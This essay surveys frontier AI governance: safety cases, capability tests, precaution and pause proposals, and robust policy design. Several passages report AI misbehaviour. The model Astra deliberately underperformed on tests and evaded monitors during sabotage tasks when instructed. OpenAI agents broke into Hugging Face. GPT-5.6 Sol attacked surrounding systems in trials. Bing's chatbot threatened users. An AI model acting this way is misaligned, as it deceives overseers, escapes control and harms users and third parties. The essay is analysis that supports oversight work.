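Capability thresholds let a developer continue until a test finds something worrying, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that continuing is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, but describes the methods as immature.

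Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The developer might describe the barriers between the training computers and the internet, report the results of its own attacks on them, and explain how staff would notice a breach. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that nobody had tested a service the model uses to download software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests that could supply some of this evidence, in which teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environment and reach the live internet.

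In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier training runs continue. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, any of whom could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

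In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that these measures would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to any new stage.

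### Tests that reach their limit

Thresholds and safety cases both depend on tests, and some tests are becoming too easy for the best models. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours. It called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench raises the same problem, since a model that solves every task could be slightly or far better than the test requires.

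The need for a buffer makes this less serious in some cases and more serious in others. If a model became dangerous when it could complete 30-hour tasks, the illustrative 42% trigger would be about 13 hours, which METR can measure. If the dangerous level were 100 hours, the trigger would be 42 hours, and METR's current tasks couldn't show whether a model had passed it.

Developers can write harder tests, but these take a lot of expert time. If three experts each attempted 50 tasks that took 40 hours apiece, they would work 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person. By the time they finished, developers might already have models that could do most of the tasks.

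Karnofsky's approach is less demanding: developers can test models on tasks easier than the dangerous ones, and treat any model that passes as though it might be dangerous. OpenAI did something similar on 7 August, when it tightened its rules before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. This caution protects people even when a test cannot measure the top of a model's abilities, but it will also restrict some harmless models. Once every new model passes the easy test, the developer needs another way to tell which ones are safe to release, and a safety case is one candidate.

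### Models that recognise tests

A low test score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported experiments in which staff told the model to do badly on tests without being detected, and it succeeded. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These experiments show that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it does so without being told to. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests it may be able to evade the monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

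Recognising a test can also make a model look better behaved than it is. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the trials that simulated the original conditions, whereas Astra never did. Astra may well be safer, but a model that recognised the test would have produced the same result.

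High scores are more trustworthy than low ones, because a model can underperform on a test more easily than it can score above its ability. Memorised answers could explain a high score on an old test, but not a successful attack on a flaw that nobody had reported. OpenAI's finding that Astra was dangerous is therefore better supported than the opposite finding would have been.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two measures OpenAI has proposed. Developers would track whether models recognise tests, and would halt a training run if this recognition reached set levels. They would also stop automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, because a model penalised when its reasoning reveals cheating may learn to stop revealing it. Neither measure would detect a model that recognised a test without revealing it.

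### Companies that judge themselves

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests on Astra, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough, while it stood to earn money from the release. Its proposed vetoes would let one worried manager stop a training run, but all those managers would work for the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, which adds some distance but does not make the process independent.

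The usual reply is that voluntary policies were meant to be a first step. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that governments should eventually regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves. This has happened to a limited extent. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices matched the Californian and European requirements. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide most of its contents.

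Outsiders can also check whether a company is keeping its promises. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by GovAI in September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that assessors who work inside a company can better examine risks that depend on its internal systems and practices. OpenAI brought in such assessors in November, though with less access than its employees have. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute wants to help developers agree on better practices, which might later become formal standards, but it is not seeking to make any of them compulsory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

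On 30 November OpenAI proposed something close to an if-then commitment for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor what their models do. Common rules would address the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge, because a company that stopped would know that its rivals had to stop too.

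OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers would not run out of text the way they run out of difficult tasks, but perplexity is a poor measure of a specific danger such as skill in designing weapons. The Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are also hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but nobody outside the company can verify them because it calculated them from internal code.

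In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Until someone settles these questions, a company that wants to keep training can claim to be below the threshold, and outsiders will have little evidence to contradict it.

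## The case for restricting AI before harm is proven

Under an if-then commitment, a developer can continue its work until a test detects something dangerous. People who favour precaution think this is the wrong default for the worst risks, because tests may not detect the danger until it is too late. They would restrict AI before anyone has proved it harmful, although they disagree about how much.

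### Failures that leave no second attempt

Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People have learned to deal with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters largely by trial and error. Bostrom called this approach "unworkable" for existential risks, because nobody could learn from the error. He concluded that people have to anticipate new threats, act decisively against them, and accept the moral and economic costs.

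Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. Some failures, such as losing control of an AI system that can resist every attempt to stop it, could leave nobody able to try again.
2. No such failure has happened, so all the evidence about how to prevent one comes from theory or from weaker systems.
3. Evidence from weaker systems may mislead, because a method that controls a system too weak to escape may fail on a stronger one.
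4. A developer who goes ahead anyway is staking everyone's future on an assumption that nobody has been able to test.
5. Developers should therefore show that such a system is safe before they build it, and should not build it if they can't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, make the argument forcefully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can study and correct their mistakes only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, but their methods have to work afterwards, in conditions they have never been able to test. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach to repair in space. Many probes have failed despite the tests.

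People have sometimes been able to assess a catastrophic risk in advance. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk at the time because people did not yet know that it was impossible. The physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to investigate the danger with calculations. AI developers have no comparable theory, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) observe in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that developers can so far test large models only by trial and error.

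### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the first attempt to build or use an AI system powerful enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe must succeed. But in 2022 he complained that Yudkowsky often treated this as meaning that nobody can learn anything useful before that attempt. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures with weaker systems. He thinks the lack of a second attempt makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists, because nothing forces a company to solve it before building the dangerous system.

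Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that lessons from earlier work would probably not carry over to a much more capable system. This is weaker than claiming that nothing can be learned from earlier work, but it leads to nearly the same policy. Bostrom's claim is narrower, since the only learning he rules out is learning from the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues are closer to Christiano. They want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would make little sense if research before the critical attempt were useless. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that there will be a single critical attempt, because they expect smaller failures to give warning.

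People who agree that there may be no second attempt can reach different conclusions about how strict to be, depending on whether they think researchers can learn from present models. If researchers can, a delay gives them time to learn more before the critical attempt. Otherwise, extra years with present models would help very little, and a ban would have to last until someone found another way to establish safety.

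### How strict precaution could be

Bengio and colleagues want to move the burden of proof to developers. They point out that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model might show the ability in a slightly different setting or after further training. Under their proposal, developers would have to present safety cases for their most powerful systems. Governments would decide how much risk was acceptable, pay experts to examine each case, and hold developers liable if their claims proved false. Governments would also prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research would face few obstacles.

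Bengio and colleagues think people could accept this even if they disagree about how capable AI will become, since it is easier to show that a weak model is safe. For a very powerful model, the same rule could amount to a ban. Suppose a government demanded 95% confidence that a model would fail disastrously in fewer than one task in a million, and the developer had only test results to offer. If the chance of failure per task is p, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer needs enough tasks to bring this down to 5%:

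(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

That is about three million tasks without a disaster, and even these would prove little if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. The developer would also need other evidence, for example that barriers would contain the model if it misbehaved.

Another option is to limit how fast AI improves, so that safety work can keep up. Developers would still build more capable systems, but later. This demands less than proof of safety in one respect, because a developer could proceed once the delay ended even if important questions remained open.

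Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to ban everyone from building superintelligent AI. States would gather the most advanced AI chips in places that inspectors could monitor, and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of about eight of the best 2024 chips unmonitored. They would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that states might have to use military force against a data centre whose owners refused to stop.

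### When precaution forbids the precautions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strongest forms of precaution contradict themselves. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that nobody could follow a rule requiring regulators to act against any possible risk to health or safety, however weak the evidence and however high the cost, because acting against one risk usually creates another. A regulator who keeps an untested medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease, so the rule would forbid both approving the medicine and refusing it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they concentrate on whichever danger is most vivid. Military enforcement of an AI ban would be an extreme example of a precaution that creates a new risk, since it could start a war between nuclear powers.

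US regulators faced this problem with bacon in the 1970s. Scientists had found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning, so banning them could also have killed people. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the suspected substances. Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that addresses only one danger, but regulators can often design a precaution that addresses both.

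Sunstein himself supports precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that governments should be willing to pay something for option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until they know more. Suppose that releasing a model has a 90% chance of bringing $10 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of doing $50 billion of damage. Waiting a year reduces the benefits to $8 billion, but research during the year may reveal whether the model is harmful. The average results would be:

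| Illustrative case | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm is irreversible and research would reveal it | $4.0 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Developer could limit the damage to $5 billion by withdrawing the model | $8.5 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Harm is irreversible and research would reveal nothing | $4.0 billion | $2.2 billion |

Delaying the release of an AI model is better only if the harm is irreversible and people learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing, the developer releases the model a year later with the same chance of disaster and less to gain.

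Sunstein suggested that when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, regulators might sometimes use the maximin rule and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, provided this does not mean giving up too much. If a halt to AI only postponed its benefits, the rule would favour a halt. But if a halt might let a dictatorship overtake everyone else and keep power permanently, both options would have catastrophic worst outcomes. Regulators would then have to judge which catastrophe was more likely, again relying on forecasts that nobody has much reason to trust.

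### Calls to pause or slow AI

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them, but the leading companies did not pause.

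Employees at AI companies took up the question in July 2026 in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compared studying them to learn how to control powerful AI with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models a "gold mine" of insight, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

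Amodei's criticism of the 2023 letter is strong with respect to alignment research. But he also welcomes a slowdown because society needs time to discuss how to use AI, and legislators could also have used extra time in 2023.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal estimate and does not come from a published model.

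Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
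3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complied.

The evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, this arrangement lets outsiders watch Anthropic but does not slow it down. Everything that would slow development depended on others. Companies would need the US government to exempt them from competition law before they could discuss limits with competitors, and an international speed limit would need a treaty. Amodei compared such a limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought it was barely possible.

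### What companies and governments did

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would not prevent accidents inside the company or stop AI systems from helping to build their successors.

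Governments were less receptive. Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US president Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Romero wrote that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House also signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, which Amodei says encourages steps similar to his evaluators, but neither the accord nor the hotline limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

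On 30 November, Amodei announced his own first delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) and other news reports. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and planned to move more than 100 others. It described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

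Anthropic's six-week delay is short compared with the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company would have to pause for half of every year to make only as much progress as before. Anthropic's delay was also partial, applying only to pretraining. The company had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month.

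In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess a leading model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every leading company would have to admit evaluators. A regulator would set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without corresponding improvements in safety, though Amodei did not propose where they should be.

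The most novel proposal would slow the use of AI systems to build their successors. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next leading models, except for safety work. A regulator could lengthen this period. The company could presumably keep using its previous model for development, so progress would continue, but people would have some time to study the new model before it helped build the next one. The exception for safety work partly answers Sunstein's objection, because researchers would not lose a tool they might need to make AI safer.

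By early December these were still proposals. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic was preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, which might make a law more likely. The evaluators were working but still lacked full access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributed this partly to the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that mandatory risk reports would have much effect on a company that wanted to evade their purpose.

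### Lost benefits and determined rivals

Precaution can lead to deaths if it delays something useful. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a future treatment would save 100,000 people a year, delaying it by six weeks would result in about 11,500 more deaths. But a six-week delay in training a model would not necessarily delay the treatment by as much, since laboratory work, clinical trials and approval also take time. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic restrictions could also make society less safe. Several researchers have tried to weigh the losses from delay against the risk of catastrophe in models of how fast AI should develop.

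Bostrom's reasoning suggests that competing companies will take too little care. He describes reducing existential risk as a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A company that delays a model bears most of the cost, while everyone shares the added safety. Anthropic's delay may have cost it less than this implies, because its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay.

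Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. By these estimates, if China continued at full speed, the United States could not slow down by one or two years and still expect to keep its lead. Amodei wants to hold China back with export controls on AI chips and measures against the theft and copying of models. For his plan to work, these would have to extend the American lead considerably, or China would have to slow down too.

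Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, partly because China might not push much further once it had caught up. He asked Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would still refuse, competition is not his decisive objection, and the two disagree about whether developers can make AI safe. Amodei believes they can, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise lets Anthropic continue until it is convinced of the danger, whereas Bengio and colleagues would have it stop unless it could convince others that the risk was acceptable.

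### How often alarms prove false

Opponents of precaution often say it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency series that mostly describes real dangers governments were slow to act on. They collected 88 alleged cases of overregulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed measures and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

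Four of the 88 cases alleged to be false alarms qualified as such. In these cases, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, hesitated to allow food irradiation, and had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease that did not return as expected. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. For another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. The rest included alarms that governments never acted on and measures that reduced one danger but created another.

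Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence refutes many of the critics' examples, but their count of four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't measure how often precautions prove unnecessary. They started with cases that critics had complained about, most of them from a handful of publications, rather than a sample of all precautionary regulations. If all the unsettled cases proved to be false alarms, the count would rise from four to about 33, more than a third of the total. Their definition also excludes heavy regulation of small but real risks, and harmful scares that led to no regulation. For example, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella after a small study suggested a link with autism, but this did not count because no government restricted the vaccine.

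The review's publisher, the European Environment Agency, also favoured precaution. Its chapter in the same volume, *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to precaution partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who demand too much evidence. The review is still useful because Hansen and Tickner explained their criteria and listed all 88 cases, but someone less sympathetic to precaution might have classified some of them differently.

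A precaution against a danger that never arrives may still have been a reasonable decision. In January 1976, a flu virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919 made 12 soldiers ill at a US Army base, and one of the soldiers died. The government responded with a $135 million vaccination programme. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so if the vaccine could have prevented a pandemic of that size, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of one was above about 3.5%. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, because in their experience a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. But this calculation omits some deaths that the programme caused. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the head of the government's disease control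 centre and a few colleagues rejected this because they thought the vaccine would take too long to distribute.

US officials learned within about a year that the epidemic was not coming. Under a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, officials might never learn whether the fear was mistaken, because nobody would build the system that could show it. If governments only slowed development, people would still gather evidence from each new model, and governments could relax or tighten the limits in response.

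## The case for policies that hold up in many futures

A government that cannot tell whether AI is a minor danger or a grave one could choose a robust policy, which does tolerably well in both cases. The best-known way to look for one is robust decision-making. Lempert and colleagues set out this method in their 2003 RAND book, using sustainable development as their example, and analysts have since applied it to floods, water supply and national defence.

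### Planning without a forecast

Planners usually start with a prediction and then choose whatever works best if the prediction is right. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two problems with this approach. People who disagree about the prediction argue over it instead of discussing what to do, and people who agree may choose a plan that fails if the prediction is wrong.

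Robust decision-making starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the plan and test it again. They may also choose trends to watch, called signposts, and decide beforehand how to change course if a trend passes a set level.

RAND used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California whose 2005 plan did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency met its targets. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200. Costs were high when three things happened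 together: rainfall declined by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the region's aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

RAND then tested the same plan with a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version that also recycled more water and stored more from wet years, which failed in 25 futures. Adopting every improvement would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out. Even customers who doubted climate change could support the plan, because they did not have to agree on how likely a drier future was. These results come from a model, so they show only that the plan could cope with the dangers RAND had included.

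Writers on AI policy have borrowed the idea of testing policies against many futures more often than the computation behind it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws on RAND's work to criticise AI companies' safety policies. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives officials five scenarios to test their policies against, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals for managing AGI fail this test. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes a framework that public bodies could use whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but he has not tested it.

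The computation is hard to do for AI policy because nobody has a good model to run. Hydrologists can estimate how much less water will reach an aquifer if rainfall drops by 10%, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much a licensing law would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system.

### Choosing by regret

Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much more a policy loses in a given future than the best available policy would have lost in that future. The table below gives a small example, with invented losses and the regrets in brackets.

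| Policy | Negligible AI risk | Moderate AI risk | Severe AI risk | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No special rules | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Monitoring and emergency powers | 3 (3) | 8 (0) | 40 (10) | 10 |
| Halt | 30 (30) | 30 (22) | 30 (0) | 30 |

If the risk is severe, a government with no special rules loses 100 when it could have lost 30 by halting AI development, so its regret is 70. Monitoring with emergency powers is the best policy in only one future, but it is never more than 10 worse than the best. A government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would choose monitoring. A government following the maximin rule, which Sunstein suggested for some catastrophes, would choose the halt instead, because it would lose at most 30.

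The case for monitoring depends on the assumption that it loses only 40 in the severe case. If emergency powers worked badly and the loss rose to 60, monitoring would tie with the halt. At 65, the government's largest regret from monitoring would be 35, and the halt would win. Suppose the loss is 40 if the powers work and 100 if they fail. The average loss is then below 60 only if the powers work more than two times in three. For them to work, officials would have to notice the danger in time, have the legal authority to stop it, and employ people who know how. Even then, they might be too late if a foreign government had already stolen the model's weights.

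Lempert and colleagues also ask what someone would have to believe to prefer a different policy. Leave out the moderate case, and let p be the probability that the risk is severe and not negligible. The average losses are:

- no special rules: 100p
- monitoring and emergency powers: 3 + 37p
- halt: 30

Monitoring has the lowest average loss if p is between about 5% and 73%. If the emergency powers work badly, monitoring's average loss is 3 + 62p and the range shrinks to between 8% and 44%. Two officials who put p at 10% and 40% could therefore agree on monitoring whether the powers work well or badly. An official who put p at 60% could agree only if the powers worked well.

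### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Sunstein's argument for paying to keep a choice open came from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area. If the planner expects to learn later how valuable the area is, they should be slower to develop it than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, because they can still develop the land later but cannot restore it once they have. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk. The same year, Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect".

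Publishing a model's weights is like developing the land, because the developer gives up a choice it cannot get back. But laws can also be hard to reverse, so option value is a reason to hesitate before passing a strict law as well as before releasing a model.

Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct applies in both cases. He was wary of large projects that take many years to build. An electricity company that orders one huge power station has to guess demand a decade ahead, while one that builds small stations one at a time can stop after the second if demand is lower than expected.

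*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes an AI bill that would have been hard to correct. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the cutoff, whereas a regulator with authority over the definition could have updated it much faster. But Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed figure to assure startups that the law would not reach them, and a regulator who can change the definition quickly cannot offer the same assurance.

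### Radical Optionality

Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, which published the essay in April 2026, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow there. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later.

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody knows what such AI could do or how best to manage it. Governments will have to oversee it to some extent, because it will have military uses. Finally, governments will need years to build the necessary expertise. Their plan is "radical" because they would accept almost any amount of public spending or political effort, but very little harm to innovation.

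Many of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give officials better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive facts to the government in confidence, and auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Employees could report a serious danger without fear of dismissal, even if their employer had broken no law. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without any warning.

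They think reporting would take very little work. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the US Commerce Department the equivalent of one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Governments would also need people who could understand the reports. Winter and Bullock want Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which has about a tenth of the budget of its British counterpart. They also suggest a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. To protect model weights, the government would write security standards and could require companies to meet them before receiving federal contracts.

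Winter and Bullock oppose banning state AI laws before Congress has replaced them. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so if the ban had turned out to be a mistake, Congress might have taken a long time to correct it.

Their argument for spending almost without limit is weaker. They claim that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% justifies its cost a thousand times over. That requires a benefit 20,000 times the cost. A $1 billion programme would have to bring $20 trillion in benefits when it worked, which is conceivable if it prevented a global disaster but not if it slightly improved an agency's reports. The claim also relies on guessing a probability, which robust planners try to avoid. But the same programme would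 break even with a 5% chance of saving $20 billion, so most of these measures can be justified without the larger claim.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that postponing even modest AI rules can prevent anyone from gathering the better evidence of danger that some people want to wait for.

AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on which decisions had caused it. Companies may also avoid writing down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer could use internal documents in court, such as an engineer's email about a design fault. Outside researchers cannot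 fill all the gaps, since they mostly study what is easy to measure. For example, they can easily catch a model making openly prejudiced statements but have more trouble detecting subtle bias in the words it associates with different groups.

Casper and colleagues compare today's debate over AI with those over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industries that would have had to pay for regulation emphasised doubts about the science. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Early researchers on the ozone layer and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led others to look for it. If governments and funders had waited for signs of damage before paying attention, the damage might have taken longer to find.

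These examples show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but all four dangers were real. In 1976 the US government set up a swine flu programme to counter a danger that never arrived, and people who asked for more evidence then would have been right. An AI company's call for more research may be both self-interested and correct.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the information that would show whether a ban is necessary.

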